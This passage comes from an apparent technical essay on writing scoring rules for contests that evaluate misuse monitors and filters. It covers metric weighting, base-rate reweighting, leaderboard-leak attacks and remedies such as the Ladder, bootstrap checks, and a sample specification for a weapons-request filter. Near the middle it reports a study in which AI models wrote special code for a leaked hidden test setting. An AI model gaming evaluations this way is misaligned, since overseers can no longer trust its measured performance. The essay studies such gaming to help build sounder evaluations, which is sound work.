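The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either alone. Sending more prompts raised the error. Another combination beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. These gains are uncertain because the error bars overlap and the team evaluated the range of thresholds on the test data.

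A probe's rank as a standalone monitor can be a poor guide to how well it would work as a first stage. The running-average probe that came 14th flagged 1% of short ordinary prompts and missed 7% of attacks on average. Another probe, which came 15th, flagged 2% and missed 3%. Either would be a promising first stage for short prompts, where passing on 2% of traffic adds little compute. For long prompts, the second probe flagged 44% of ordinary traffic, so it would send the language model nearly half of the inputs that take the most compute to process. The published results don't show whether the selected probe would miss as few attacks if its threshold were lowered to pass on the same share of traffic, and a developer choosing a first stage would need that comparison.

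## Writing the scoring rules of a contest or evaluation

Once an organiser knows what a flag triggers and how bad each mistake is, they still have to decide how to combine several metrics, how to make the test set represent real traffic, how much to tell entrants about their scores, and how big a lead must be to count.

### Combining several metrics

A weighted sum combines several results into one score. In *How to Host a Data Competition*, Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues (2019) describe how they chose the weights for a contest to find radioactive sources from simulated readings taken along city streets. Entrants earned points for detecting, identifying and locating each source. Experts proposed weights, and the organisers tested them on mock entries with known faults, such as one that got everything right except highly enriched uranium. They then adjusted the weights until the ranking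 matched the experts' priorities. For a misuse monitor, good mock entries would be one that flags everything, one that flags nothing, and one that misses every attack hidden in a long document.

If the score is a weighted sum of components, entrants will neglect the ones that earn the fewest points for the effort. A good result on one component can also hide a failure on another, as with the Google probe that missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

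A contest can also set a minimum standard on one metric and rank the entries that meet it on another. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) did this for software that disguises a speaker's voice. It measured privacy by equal error rate and had four categories, with minimums of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Within each category, it ranked entries separately on how well they preserved words and how well they preserved emotion. Under this method, entrants have no reason to exceed the minimum, and an entry that falls just short gets no credit. The method still suits most misuse filters, because their operators usually have a hard limit on false alarms.

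Separate tables let each reader choose a metric, but they invite entrants to specialise in one table and neglect the others. The rankings can also differ a lot. Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge*, report these results for the top five teams at detecting unprocessed synthetic speech:

| Team | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
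| ISPL | 79% | 5% | 0.87 |
| Viper-Purdue | 74% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Anon_Peking | 77% | 29% | 0.74 |
| JAIST-HIS | 46% | 10% | 0.68 |
| DMF | 86% | 51% | 0.67 |

DMF came last of the five on balanced accuracy, the official metric, but would have come first on true positive rate (TPR). The team's argument that missing a fake is usually worse than a false alarm may be true, but it doesn't justify DMF's threshold. If fakes and real recordings are equally common, DMF's flags are better than ISPL's only when a miss is at least 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but flagging every recording is better than either once a miss is 4.5 times as bad.

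### Reweighting to the expected base rate

A test set with 1,000 attacks and a realistic base rate of 0.1% would need 999,000 harmless cases. Organisers normally use a more balanced set, and they can correct for this with weights. If a share s of the test cases is harmful, and the share in real traffic is π, the weights are

harmful case: π/s

harmless case: (1 − π)/(1 − s).

If half the test cases are harmful (s = 0.5) but only one in 1,000 cases in real traffic is (π = 0.001), harmful cases get a weight of 0.002 and harmless ones 1.998, so each harmless case counts 999 times as much as each harmful one. Precision, F1, accuracy, log loss and the Brier score all need these weights, while TPR, FPR and AUC are the same with or without them. The organiser should announce π so that entrants give probabilities for real traffic instead of guessing the mix in the test set.

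Weights can't make up for a shortage of harmless cases. Suppose a monitor is tested on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless cases, and each harmless case counts 1,000 times as much as an attack. If the monitor catches 90% of the attacks and raises no false alarms, its weighted precision is 100%. A single false alarm would reduce it to 47%.

The same method corrects for the mix of harmless cases. Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend using many cases of medium difficulty, since cases that everyone gets right or wrong don't help rank entrants. But such a test set can make a monitor look worse than it would be in use. Suppose half of the harmless test cases are chemistry questions, which make up only 1% of harmless traffic. A monitor that flags 2% of the chemistry questions and 0.05% of the other harmless cases has an unweighted FPR of about 1%. On real traffic its FPR would be 0.07%, within a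 0.1% budget.

### How a leaderboard leaks the answers

Many contests score submissions on a public test set while the contest is open and decide the winner on a private one. The public scores can reveal the hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack in which an entrant submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score better than 50%, and takes their majority vote on each case. With 4,000 public cases and 1,000 submissions, the vote would be right on about 61% of the public cases but only 50% of new ones. An honest team can do something similar by accident if it tries many small changes and keeps those that raise its public score.

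Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one:

1. Choose a step size, such as 0.01, and start without a best score.
2. Calculate the average loss of each new submission on the public test set.
3. If the loss is lower than the best published score by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

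Under the Ladder, if a team's best loss is 0.20, a submission with a loss of 0.195 leaves its score unchanged, while one with a loss of 0.184 produces a new score of 0.18. The team can't tell which of its failed submissions came close, so it has much less information to overfit to. With k submissions and n test cases, the attack can give an ordinary leaderboard an error that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's error grows at most with the cube root of log(kn)/n, so thousands of extra submissions make little difference.

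A second version needs no step size because it requires an improvement of at least one standard error, calculated from the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt used this version to replay 1,785 submissions to a contest on the platform Kaggle, and the top ten barely changed. The contest had little overfitting, so the trial shows that the Ladder does little harm to a leaderboard that is already reliable. It does not show that the contest needed the Ladder.

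The Ladder has some weaknesses:

- **Small test sets.** Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, built a model one feature at a time, each time keeping the feature behind the last published improvement. On simulated data with about 40 public cases and no real pattern to find, the model's error fell to about 0.4 on the leaderboard, while its expected error on new data was about 1. They suggest publishing an average over random resamples of the test cases instead of the exact score. They also extend the method to metrics that aren't simple averages over cases, as AUC is not.
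- **Multiple accounts.** In the analysis in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds.
- **Multiple metrics.** Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random combinations of two models. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on one overall score, the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 48.5% of trials. When it revealed the task-by-task scores of every entry that no earlier one had beaten across the board, this happened in 95.2% of trials. Separate tables therefore give entrants more to exploit than a weighted sum does.

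### How much overfitting happens in practice

These attacks are deliberate, and ordinary contests have had much less trouble. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests and found little overfitting, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Forty of the contests were scored by AUC and 15 by log loss, though the data on those allowed only a rougher check. Most of the exceptions had small test sets or public and private sets that differed in kind. One had about 4,000 cases, but from only seven people. The paper suggests a minimum of 10,000 test cases.

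Developers who repeatedly tune a monitor on the same validation set run a similar risk. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overtuning in about 40% of the tuning runs it analysed.

AI agents now do much of this tuning, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents developed models for eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well on fresh data as agents that saw exact scores. An organiser can therefore withhold a lot of detail about scores without slowing real progress much.

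*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found more problems when the final test used different conditions. Three AI models rewrote programs to run faster on graphics chips and received detailed feedback on a few settings. Of 53 improvements, 16 failed to carry over to a hidden setting excluded from the feedback, although two of those had innocent explanations. One program ran eight times as fast as the original in the measured settings but slower in the hidden one. Some task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the hidden setting, and in four cases a model wrote special code for it. None did so after Gallego removed the disclosure.

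Together, these studies suggest that entrants are more likely to over-adapt to the kinds of case they get feedback on than to memorise individual labels. A larger public test set won't prevent this over-adapting. The private set needs to include kinds of attack that entrants have had no feedback on and can't easily guess.

### Two recent designs

SAFE, the synthetic-speech contest, kept all its recordings secret. Teams submitted programs up to five times a day, and the organisers ran them without internet access. Each program had to return a score and a verdict of real or generated. In the first round, 12 teams made more than 700 submissions. ISPL won with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on raw synthetic speech, 0.80 on compressed or otherwise processed speech, and 0.66 on speech altered to evade detection.

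Trapeznikov and colleagues describe the feedback as minimal, but the leaderboard gave separate results for each of 17 anonymised sources. ISPL's balanced accuracy averaged 0.91 on the seven speech generators in the public set and 0.82 on the six hidden ones. The gap could be a sign of overfitting, or the hidden generators may have been harder. The final test set also included the whole public set, so part of each team's final score came from recordings it had already received feedback on. Keeping the two sets separate would have been better.

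The NTIRE 2026 contest in detecting deepfaked faces limited the number of attempts instead. According to *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026), teams could check their progress on only 100 validation images, then had 24 hours and one submission for a test set of 1,000 images. The organisers re-ran the top entries on another 1,000 images, which included a new forgery method and two new kinds of image damage. They ranked entries by AUC to avoid penalising teams whose thresholds didn't suit unfamiliar images.

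| Team | AUC, first test | AUC, private test | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal | 0.922 | 0.917 | 1 |
| INTSIG | 0.890 | 0.882 | 2 |
| AntInternational | 0.923 | 0.869 | 3 |

AntInternational led the first test by less than 0.002 AUC, but the standard error of each AUC was about 0.009. The private test separated the top two more clearly. An operator still can't learn from the contest how many real faces any of these detectors would reject, because entrants didn't have to commit to a threshold. SAFE's format provides that information, while NTIRE's protects better against fitting the test set, and an organiser can combine the two.

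### Checking whether a lead is real

A paired bootstrap estimates how easily chance could have produced a lead. The evaluator draws test cases at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, scores both entrants on it, and records the difference. After about 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the test results don't establish which entrant is better.

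Scoring both entrants on the same sample matters because they often make the same mistakes. Suppose one monitor catches 620 of 1,000 attacks and another catches 600. If the first catches 30 attacks that the second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses, the lead of two percentage points is more than three standard errors. If those numbers are 210 and 190, the same lead is only one standard error.

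The bootstrap has to draw independent units, which may be much larger than single cases. If the 1,000 attacks are variations on 50 templates, the evaluator should draw whole templates. A lead that comes entirely from one template will then vanish in the 36% of samples that leave that template out.

When comparing the winner with several rivals, the evaluator should also correct for the number of comparisons. Blum and Hardt did this for the top ten entries in the Kaggle contest and found that the leader differed significantly from only two of the other nine.

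Even a statistically solid lead may depend on the metric. The evaluator can recompute the ranking with half and double the false-alarm budget, with different penalties for a miss, and with each type of attack left out in turn. If the winner changes, the evaluator should report which operators would be better off with another entry. Organisers can run the same checks on mock entries before the contest, while they can still change the rules.

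### A complete specification

Suppose an operator wants a filter that refuses requests for help with weapons. The operator can tolerate refusing 0.1% of harmless conversations and expects about one conversation in 1,000 to be harmful. The numbers below are judgement calls unless they are calculated.

| Item | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | A flag stops the answer, with no human review | This is how the operator will use the filter |
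| Alarm unit | One conversation, flagged if any exchange crosses the threshold | One flag is enough to spoil a conversation for an honest user |
| Test set | 30,000 ordinary conversations from different users, and 1,000 attacks using 100 methods, half of them new to entrants | The false-alarm limit needs many harmless cases, and the attack results need many independent methods |
| Output | A probability of harm after each exchange, for a base rate of 0.1%, and one threshold fixed in advance | The threshold tests the filter as it would run, and the probabilities let the operator change it later |
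| Main metric | Share of attacks flagged before the harmful answer is complete | A later flag prevents nothing |
| Minimum standards | At most 20 false alarms in the 30,000 conversations, at most 30 in a separate set of 3,000 harmless chemistry and biology questions, and at least 25% of each of five broad kinds of attack caught | Entrants can't sacrifice one group of users or ignore one kind of attack |
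| Tie-break | If the bootstrap can't separate the leaders, the lowest log loss on final probabilities, weighted to the base rate and clipped at one in a million | Good probabilities are useful if the budget changes, and clipping stops one wrong label from making the score infinite |
| Feedback | Ten submissions per team on a separate public set, each answered only with whether it met the standards and clearly beat the team's best | Entrants learn whether they are improving, but little about individual cases |
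| Prize | Money shared in proportion to each qualifying entry's lead over a published baseline | A gamble for first place gains little |

The limit of 20 false alarms is stricter than the 30 that a rate of 0.1% would produce on average. A filter with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% has only about a 3.5% chance of passing, while one with an FPR of 0.05% has a 92% chance. A test with the minimum of 2,995 harmless conversations would allow no false alarms, so the better filter would fail 78% of the time. Entrants need a similar number of harmless conversations for training to set their thresholds sensibly.

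A random sample of 30,000 conversations would also contain about 30 real attacks. A filter that caught most of them could exceed the limit if those catches were counted as false alarms. Reviewers therefore have to read every flagged conversation before counting it as a false alarm.

The precision of the measured TPR depends more on the number of attack methods (100) than on the number of attacks (1,000). At a TPR of 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if every attack is independent, but about 4.9 points if a filter catches either all or none of the attacks that use a given method.

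The prize rule still allows some gambling. An entrant near the baseline has little to lose, and anyone can lower their threshold and hope to stay within 20 false alarms. Near-copies of a good entry would also earn money, so the rules need to limit each team to one account and one final entry.

### If the monitor fed a review queue

Now suppose that a team reads the 200 most suspicious conversations out of a million each day, and the monitor never refuses anything. The main metric becomes the number of attacks among those 200. Entrants no longer need a threshold, and the rules no longer need limits on false alarms, because the team always reads 200 conversations. The rules can keep the minimum for each kind of attack, measured by the share of the 1,000 test attacks that would score high enough to be among the 200.

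Late flags count in full if the team reads the logs the next morning. The monitor should now combine nearly identical requests from one user into one alarm, because 50 of them would otherwise take up a quarter of the queue. Log loss is no longer a useful tie-break, since only the order matters. The average number of attacks found in queues of 100 to 400 would be better, because the size of the team may change. The limits on feedback and the prize rule can stay the same.

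The test set would have to be much larger. With 30,000 harmless conversations representing nearly a million, each counts as about 33, so six of them would fill the queue and the ranking would depend on a handful of cases. It would be better to run every entry on a full day's traffic and have reviewers read each entry's top 400 conversations, the longest queue in the tie-break. They wouldn't need to label the rest, because those labels would affect neither the main metric nor the tie-break.
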